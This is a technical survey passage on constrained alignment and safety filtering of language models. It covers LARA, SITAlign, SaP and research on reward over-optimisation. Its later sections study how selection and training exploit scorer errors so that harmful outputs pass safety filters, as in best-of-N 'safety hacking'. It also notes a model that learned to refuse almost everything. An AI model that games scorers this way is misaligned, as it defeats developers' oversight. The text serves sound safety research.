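LARA, which Chittepu and colleagues published in July 2026, optimises a single number instead of a text. It starts from the Safe RLHF problem, with its limit $\tau$ on the mean cost. For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$. Substituting this policy into the dual function gives

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\tau .$$

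The formula contains only averages over the frozen model's responses, so a developer can sample some responses, score them once and find the best $\lambda$ without training the language model.

The slope of $D$ is again the limit minus the mean cost $C(\lambda)$. Differentiating once more shows how the mean cost reacts to the multiplier:

$$C'(\lambda)=-\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(c\mid x)\big]\le 0 .$$

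The variance is over the reweighted responses to each prompt. Raising $\lambda$ by a small $\delta$ multiplies each response's weight by $\exp(-\delta c/\beta)$, which moves probability from higher-cost responses to lower-cost ones. The mean cost therefore never rises, and it stays the same only if all responses to each prompt have the same cost.

This makes binary search possible. If the mean cost is within the limit at $\lambda=0$, no penalty is needed. Otherwise, the program tests the middle of an interval, keeps the upper half if the mean cost is too high and the lower half if it is too low, and repeats.

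### A calibration with three responses

Suppose there is one prompt, and the frozen model's three sampled responses are the answers A, B and C from the section on fixed penalties. Their rewards are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and their costs are 3, 1 and 0. The limit on the mean cost is 1, and $\beta=0.1$. At $\lambda=0.25$, the weights are $e^{1.5}\approx4.48$ for A, the same for B, and $e^{2}\approx7.39$ for C. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 27.4%, 27.4% and 45.2%, so the mean cost is $3\cdot0.274+0.274\approx1.10$. This is slightly above the limit, so the search continues with $\lambda$ above 0.25.

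| $\lambda$ | A | B | C | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 95.2% | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 27.4% | 27.4% | 45.2% | 1.10 |
| 0.375 | 1.2% | 14.6% | 84.2% | 0.18 |
| 0.3125 | 6.6% | 22.9% | 70.5% | 0.43 |
| 0.2813 | 14.1% | 26.4% | 59.5% | 0.69 |

A few more steps narrow the multiplier down to 0.256. Each step reweights the same three responses, so the search takes almost no time.

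For each prompt, best-of-N returns the draw with the highest adjusted score $r-\lambda c$. At $\lambda=0.256$, the adjusted scores are 0.13 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.20 for C, so best-of-N returns C whenever the draws include it. If all three answers are equally likely and best-of-N takes three draws, the returned answer has a mean cost of 0.37, well below the limit of 1.

The mismatch can also raise the mean cost above the limit. With a limit of 1.5, calibration gives a multiplier of about 0.226, at which A has the highest adjusted score. With many draws, best-of-N would nearly always return A, whose cost is twice the limit.

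The calibrated multiplier is exact if the program draws responses with the calculated probabilities. Chittepu and colleagues describe it as exact for best-of-N, but best-of-N always takes the response with the top score. The two procedures differ less when $\beta$ is small, and averaging over many prompts smooths out the jumps. The number of draws also matters, and Chittepu and colleagues advise drawing at least as many responses per prompt as the calibration used.

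### LARA's results

The experiments used 20 sampled responses to each of 2,000 prompts. To allow for differences between these prompts and later ones, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data and took a value near the top of the resulting range. This took about two minutes. The table shows how the multiplier and the mean cost of best-of-20 changed with the limit for Llama-3.2-3B.

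| Limit on mean cost | Multiplier | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | infeasible | – |

The mean cost met every feasible limit, usually by about 0.13 when the constraint required a penalty, so the mismatch in the three-response example did no visible harm here. The multiplier rose tenfold when the limit was lowered from −4.25 to −4.50, because the limit was approaching the lowest mean cost that reweighting can achieve. Even a very large penalty can only select the lowest-cost sampled response to each prompt. A developer learns this from the calibration set, before any user sees a response.

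Chittepu and colleagues then compared LARA with other methods on 1,024 test prompts, using a limit of −4. When scored with separate reward and cost models, best-of-20 with the calibrated multiplier best balanced helpfulness and harmlessness among the test-time methods. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a preference-training method, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better still. Raising LARA's multiplier from 0.6 to 2.0 made the responses less helpful and only slightly less harmful.

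GPT-4o-mini ranked the methods in broadly the same order, but its scores for best-of-20 were nearly the same with multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues argue that this judge fails to separate helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scorers. That is plausible, but it's also possible that the penalty lowered the learned cost without making the responses noticeably safer.

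The limit was −4 for Llama but 0.8 for Qwen2.5-3B, because Qwen's starting model had a higher mean cost. As in HC-RLHF, the cost models were trained only on rankings, so neither limit corresponds to a known level of harm.

A theorem bounds the error of the estimated multiplier when the calibration set is finite, but the bound is too loose for practical use. One of its terms grows exponentially with the range of the scores divided by $\beta$. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, $\beta=1$ and the search interval runs from 0 to 1, a developer would need about 240 million responses per prompt to reduce that term to 0.1. The sweep over different limits is much better evidence that 20 responses per prompt can be enough.

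### Why the guarantee covers only the average

LARA uses the same multiplier for every prompt and limits only the mean cost. In the three-response example, the calibrated policy still gives response A, whose cost is three times the limit, in about 24% of cases. If every response to a prompt is harmful, the program still returns one of them.

A developer who runs best-of-20 has already scored 20 responses, so they could reject those over a per-output limit without drawing more or using a multiplier.

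For methods that choose one token at a time, the calibrated multiplier doesn't guarantee even the average. Under the best policy, the probability of the next token $y_t$ is

$$\pi_\lambda(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{r-\lambda c}{\beta}\Big)\,\Big|\,x,y_{\le t}\Big],$$

where the average runs over all the ways in which the frozen model could finish the response. Token-level methods replace this average with a score for the unfinished text. Even a perfect prediction of the final score would not be enough. Suppose $\beta=0.5$, every completion after one token has an adjusted score of 0, and completions after another token score 1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected score is 0 for both tokens. But the average of the exponentials is 1 for the first and $(e^2+e^{-2})/2\approx3.8$ for the second, so the best policy favours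 the second token.

In the Llama experiments, all three token-level methods were less helpful but less harmful than the frozen model, according to the learned scorers. Chittepu and colleagues note that these methods already made this approximation before LARA, which only supplies the multiplier.

### New multipliers at every token

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, which calculates new multipliers before every token. The idea comes from Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, according to which people often pursue one main goal and are content if the others reach an acceptable level. SITAlign maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, and requires a minimum on each of the others. With $Q_i(s_t,z)$ for the expected final value of reward $i$ if token $z$ comes next, the problem at each step is

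$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[Q_1(s_t,z)]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[Q_i(s_t,z)]\ge\tau_i .$$

This is stricter than LARA's constraint because a very safe answer to one prompt can't offset a harmful answer to another. But it still constrains an average over the possible continuations of one text.

The paper also gives evidence for where to set a threshold, which many other papers leave to the developer. The researchers generated responses to safety prompts with Zephyr-7B and scored them with a reward model on a scale from −36 to 0. They divided this scale into six equal ranges, took the same number of responses from each and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses scoring above −12 to be harmless. The researchers conclude that a response only needs to reach −12, and that a higher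 score brings little further benefit.

This is a sensible way to give an arbitrary scale a meaning, but there is little evidence behind it. The paper appears to have used 20 responses per range, so only 40 would have scored above −12. If 36 of those were harmless, the true harmless share could be from about 76% to 97%. Even if every output met this threshold, GPT-4 could still judge up to a tenth of them harmful.

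### SITAlign's approximation and win rates

To estimate $Q_i$, SITAlign considers the ten most likely next tokens and samples continuations of each from an existing model. A 100-token answer therefore requires at least 1,000 sampled continuations. Finding the multipliers iteratively at every token would take too long, so the method solves a quadratic approximation of the dual problem in closed form.

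The printed formula approximates the average of the exponentials but drops the logarithm around it, which is questionable. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, with expected harmlessness scores of −14 and −18, a helpfulness score of 0 for both, and $\beta=1$. The mean harmlessness is −16, which is 1 below the threshold of −15. The correct multiplier is 0.275, which raises the safer token's probability to 75%. The formula divides the shortfall by the mean squared score, 260, and gives a multiplier of 0.004, which raises the mean only to −15.98.

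Keeping the logarithm would replace 260 with the variance, 4. The multiplier would then be 0.25 and the mean −15.08, very close to the threshold. Adding the same constant to the reward and the threshold shouldn't change the answer, but it does with the printed formula. The experiments may have used rescaled rewards that made the error smaller.

Two theorems bound how far the method falls short of the best achievable value of the Lagrangian. The first assumes the correct multipliers are known. The second accounts for the error from approximating them, but its bound doesn't shrink as the approximation improves, because the proof replaces the actual error with the largest possible multiplier. With a threshold of size 12 and multipliers of up to 1, the bound is more than 12 points of reward. Neither theorem bounds how often responses miss a threshold.

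GPT-4 compared SITAlign's responses with a baseline model's on three tasks. The main competitor was MOD, a 2024 method by Shi and colleagues that combines several objectives using weights. On safety prompts, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's. On a task that combined helpfulness with humour, the advantage was about 10%. On summarisation with a threshold on faithfulness, SITAlign again beat MOD on the main reward.

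The researchers set lenient thresholds in these tests, so that SITAlign would win or tie half of the comparisons on the constrained quality. On safety prompts, GPT-4 could therefore rate up to half of the responses as less harmless than the baseline's. MOD scored higher on the constrained qualities, so the two methods made different trade-offs, and MOD might have matched SITAlign with different weights. Raising SITAlign's threshold lowered helpfulness, while harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off.

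### Linear limits on hidden states

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) sets limits on the model's internal activations instead of its text. Its method, SaP, learns linear limits $\phi_k^\top f\le\xi_k$, where a small network computes the features $f$ from one layer's activations. Training uses texts labelled safe or unsafe and adjusts the directions $\phi_k$ and thresholds $\xi_k$ to bring safe texts within all the limits and unsafe texts outside at least one. During generation, SaP checks the activations before each token. If they exceed a limit, it uses a few steps of a Lagrangian method to look for the nearest activations that meet all the limits, and the model continues from there.

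The average success rate across nine kinds of attack fell from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 0.1 points. Steering with an ordinary neural classifier of similar accuracy worked less well. However, the corrected Ministral model often produced incoherent text under attack, so some attacks may have failed only because the answers were useless. SaP has no formal guarantee, and activations that meet every learned limit can still lead to a harmful response.

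## When the measured cost and the intended property differ

A word count directly measures the length a user wants to limit, but a question-answering score or a harm score only estimates the intended property. Every guarantee described so far applies to the measured cost. The number of harmful responses that get past a filter depends on the scorer's errors and on whether training or search favours outputs that the scorer gets wrong.

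### What passes an imperfect filter

Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those but also rejects 2% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, 500 are harmful, and 25 of these pass. Of the 9,500 good outputs, 9,310 pass. The harmful share of the released outputs is

$$\frac{25}{25+9{,}310}\approx0.27\% .$$

The filter reduces the harmful share almost twentyfold. By its own measure the violation rate is zero, because every released output passed.

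The 0.27% applies only to this mix of prompts. If attackers send prompts that produce harmful outputs half the time, the same filter lets through 250 harmful outputs and 4,900 good ones, so 4.9% of the released outputs are harmful. If the prompts produce harmful outputs 95% of the time, 49% of the released outputs are harmful.

### Searching among the outputs that pass

Many programs draw $N$ responses, discard those over the threshold and keep the one with the highest reward. If the reward has nothing to do with the filter's errors, the harmful share stays at 0.27%. But a reward for helpfulness may favour harmful answers. In the worst case, every harmful response that passes outscores every good one, and the program releases a harmful response whenever the draws include one that passes. Each draw is harmful and passes with probability $\varepsilon=0.05\cdot0.05=0.0025$, so this happens with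 probability

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N ,$$

which is 22% for 100 draws and 92% for 1,000.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove that the probability of releasing a harmful response can approach one as the number of draws grows, however small $\varepsilon$ and the average errors of both scorers are. This can happen when harmful responses get a larger share of the very highest rewards than safe ones do, even if their average reward is no higher. In a simulation, 39% of the draws were safe and passed the filter, 1% were harmful and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The harmful responses had much lower true quality (0.2 against 0.8 for the safe ones), but the reward model's errors on them were five times as spread out. The share of released responses that were harmful rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192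 draws.

The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and kept only those with a safety score of at least 0.95. They then used a second classifier, from HarmBench, to determine which of the passing responses were actually unsafe. When the program used the Safe RLHF reward model to choose among passing responses, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. With a newer reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%.

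Both reward models chose from the same responses, so the difference comes entirely from how they ranked them. With 256 draws, every passing response was unsafe for only 1.6% of prompts. In the other unsafe cases, a safe response was available but an unsafe one had a higher reward. This happened for 11.7% of prompts with the Safe RLHF model and 5.3% with Skywork. The Safe RLHF model learned only from helpfulness rankings, which may explain why it favoured unsafe answers. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so the 9.1% probably includes some false alarms.

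### Scores that rise while quality falls

Training can exploit a scorer's errors in the same way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* without paying people to judge every output. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a proxy reward model on its labels. As training optimises the proxy score, both scores typically rise at first, but then the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023).

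In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues used such turning points as thresholds. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation and scored each line in two ways. METEOR measures its overlap with the line a person wrote, counting synonyms as matches. The intent score is 1 if a classifier finds the same intention in both lines, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. They first trained models on one score at a time, and a separate measure of quality rose and then fell. Because the two scores are correlated, they fitted a surface to the results and took its highest point. The thresholds in the main experiment were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for mean intent.

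The paper's best method requires each score to equal its threshold and otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2. The equality allows the Lagrange multiplier to become negative, so training can push a score back down when it is too high. This method gave better quality than a weighted sum whose weights came from ten trial runs, and quality held up better when training lasted three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results. A simpler version, which maximised the weighted sum but capped each score at its threshold, did less well, and its multipliers oscillated. So part of the benefit may come from staying close to the original model rather than from the caps.

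The experiment's weak point is its quality measure, which averages six automatic metrics of wording and diversity. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these metrics so that quality would peak and then fall as each score rose, and they say they weren't trying to model human preferences. The experiment therefore shows that thresholds help if such peaks exist and the developer can find them, but not that human readers would place the peaks at 0.23 and 0.48.

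Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tested the method of Moskovitz and colleagues in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, with less favourable results. They trained Alpaca-7B against proxy scorers of three sizes, with a gold model based on Llama 3 8B. The method held the proxy score near its threshold as intended, but the gold score kept changing. Many texts have the same proxy score, so a model can move from good ones to bad ones without crossing the threshold.

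Dai and colleagues also measured how the proxy's accuracy changes when responses contain unfamiliar tokens. They paired responses from training with the original model's responses to the same prompts, and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs if the responses contained only tokens that were plausible given the proxy's training data, but on 58.1% otherwise, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unfamiliar responses grew during training. The researchers' own method limits the model to familiar tokens, rather than capping its score, by assigning the lowest possible value to any unfamiliar token. This kept proxy and gold scores rising together.

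### When more draws make the answer worse

Best-of-N needs no training, but it can exploit a scorer just as well. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far its true reward falls short of that of a better policy. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary responses, $R_{\max}$ the highest possible reward, and $C$ a measure of how rarely the model gives the better policy's responses. Apart from constant factors, the shortfall is at most

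$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt N ,$$

provided that $N$ is large enough compared with $C$.

The first term shrinks with more draws because a good response becomes more likely to appear, but the second grows because responses that the scorer rarely sees and misjudges also become more likely to appear. A response with probability $1/N$ appears about once in $N$ draws but contributes little to the average error, so the scorer can be wrong about it by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt N$. With an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a response that appears once in 10,000 draws could be worthless and still have a perfect score.

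More draws therefore hurt when the scorer overrates rare bad responses. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss actually grows with $\sqrt N$. They also propose an alternative that raises a response's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, up to a limit. Its guarantee doesn't get worse with more draws. The table shows how both methods changed the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on school arithmetic, with up to 8,192 draws per question.

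| Scorer | Best-of-N | Limited reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Best-of-N with the weakest scorer gave worse answers than no selection, but with the two best scorers it did about as well as reweighting. The reweighting figures use the best setting found for each scorer, which slightly favours that method.

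Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, estimate when to stop. They rank a model's responses by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The best of $n$ draws has rank $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, so if $q(u)$ is the true quality at that rank, the mean quality is

$$f(n)=\int_0^1 q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du .$$

They prove that $f$ either is monotonic or changes direction exactly once. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the $n$ at which the slope of $f$ is zero.

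Suppose quality equals score rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the lower 95% of responses, and the top 5% are worthless texts that the scorer overrates. If we draw $n$ responses and keep the one with the highest score, its mean quality is $f(n)=\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}$. This is 0.45 with one draw, peaks at 0.62 with four, and falls to 0.32 with 20 and 0.07 with 50.

One experiment by Khalaf and colleagues resembles this example. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong about those with the highest scores. Even when only the top 5% were affected, a tuned method that picks among the draws at random, with higher probability for higher scores, earned 10% more true reward than best-of-N from about 50 draws onwards. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxy scorers on a gold model's preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where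 quality peaked and then declined, stopping at the peak avoided the decline. Where a proxy was wrong throughout, ignoring it worked best.

HedgeTune needs true scores for a calibration sample. In practice these scores come from a stronger model or an expensive judge, so they are also proxies. HedgeTune also chooses the same number of draws for every prompt, although the turning point can differ between prompts.

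### Do thresholds reduce the problem or add to it?

One argument for thresholds is that a weighted sum lets a model make up for a low score on one part with a high score on another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for AI agents, describes a reward that adds points for correct answers to points for good working habits, so a model can collect the easy points for looking careful while its answers get worse. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) argues that gains past an acceptable level should count for little, because they divert training from scores that are still too low. In *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), such gains count for nothing, because the reward is 1 if a response passes separate tests of format, length and diversity, and 0 if it fails any of them.

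If cost is not penalized below the limit, the reward does not favor outputs that stay well below it. When a higher cost allows a higher reward, the best response is right at the threshold. This is harmless for a length limit, because words can be counted exactly. But a learned score can be wrong, so an output that scores just under the limit may actually be over it.

Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, prove that under mild assumptions, the cut-off is the worst place for an output's harm score to be. Suppose that as the score rises, releasing an output becomes less valuable and rejecting it becomes more valuable. At the best cut-off, releasing and rejecting are worth the same. Releasing an output with a lower score, or rejecting one with a higher score, is worth at least that much. Ball and Haupt therefore add the distance between the score and the cut-off, $|t-0.5|$, to the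 reward in training.

With the filter in place, all four models produced outputs that GPT-4.1 rated less harmful after this training than before it. Qwen2.5-7B's harm rating fell from 0.19 to 0.04. Helpfulness changed by −0.05 to +0.13 points, on a scale where the larger models scored about 2.7. On jailbreak prompts, the share of outputs with scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 80–93% to 97–100%.

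The results support training models to keep their outputs away from the cut-off, but they don't show that ordinary training makes outputs cluster near it. Ball and Haupt compared their trained models with the original models, most of whose outputs were already far from the cut-off. They did not train a model only to pass the filter and then check where its outputs fell.

The strongest evidence against relying on thresholds is that scorers make errors far from the boundary. In the experiment by Wachi and colleagues, even responses with a safety score of at least 0.95 were often unsafe according to the second classifier. The summarisers that lowered their costs by repeating names or inserting "but" were also exploiting loopholes rather than producing borderline cases. Thresholds remove the incentive to push a score past the required level, but they can't correct scores that are wrong by a wide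 margin, and the reward can still lead the model to responses with such scores.

### Safety margins

The usual safety margin is a stricter threshold. In the filter example, suppose a lower cut-off catches 99% of harmful outputs instead of 95%, but rejects 10% of good ones instead of 2%. The harmful share of released outputs falls from 0.27% to 0.06%, and the share of all outputs rejected rises from 6.7% to 14.5%.

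For a cost with a unit, the margin below the limit can be based on the measurement error. If the true cost of an output is its measured cost plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, then an output measured exactly at the limit is over it half of the time, and one measured 1.64 below the limit is over it 5% of the time. But this assumes that the output wasn't selected for its low measured cost. If a program measures 100 drafts with the same true cost, with independent errors of the same size, and picks the draft with the lowest measurement, that draft's true cost is on average 2.5 higher than measured, so the margin has to grow with the number of drafts the program chooses from.

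Training a model to produce outputs that score far from the cut-off can make it less helpful. When Ball and Haupt trained on the filter's score alone, without a reward for helpfulness, their smallest model learned to refuse almost everything. Qwen2.5-7B stayed helpful with an 8-billion-parameter filter, but its helpfulness rating fell from 2.99 to 2.10 with a 2-billion-parameter one. The training also rewards clearly harmful outputs, since the filter can easily reject them, so a developer shouldn't use the model without the filter.

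### A second scorer

A second filter helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, the harmful share of released outputs drops from 0.27% to about 0.014%, but the two filters together reject 4% of good outputs instead of 2%. If it misses exactly the same harmful outputs, the harmful share stays at about 0.27%. Either way, every output that passes the first filter needs another evaluation.

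Scorers trained on the same data tend to share their errors. Dai and colleagues tested several ways of combining four reward models, including using the lowest of the four scores for training. Most of these runs still over-optimised, probably because all four scorers overrated the same unfamiliar responses. A scorer used in training or selection is also no longer an independent check, because both processes will favour outputs that it overrates. Developers who want an independent estimate of the error rate therefore have to keep at least one scorer, or a set of human judgements, out of the optimisation.

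Limiting how strongly the program favours high rewards also helps, but it can't remove harmful outputs that have passed the filter. Wachi and colleagues apply the same limited reweighting as Huang and colleagues after the filter, and bound the harmful share for any number of draws. If 0.27% of the passing responses are harmful, the harmful share can still reach 5.4% at a moderate setting. With the Skywork reward model, the reweighting was less safe than plain best-of-N (8.7% unsafe against 6.8%).

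### Recalibration after a change

A filter's error rates apply to the model and prompts on which a developer measured them. If new users raise the harmful share of outputs from 5% to 20%, the harmful share after filtering rises from 0.27% to 1.3%, even if the filter's error rates stay the same. A new model can also write kinds of harmful text that the filter misses more often. Repeating LARA's two-minute calibration would adjust its multiplier to the new model's scores, but it wouldn't show whether those scores still track harm.

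To find out how many released outputs are actually harmful, developers need new judgements that don't come from the scorer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human ratings, adversarial prompts and calibration checks for any system trained on a learned reward. This is expensive when failures are rare. To estimate a harmful share of 0.27% to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 10,000 released outputs, and repeat this after each substantial change to the model or its users.
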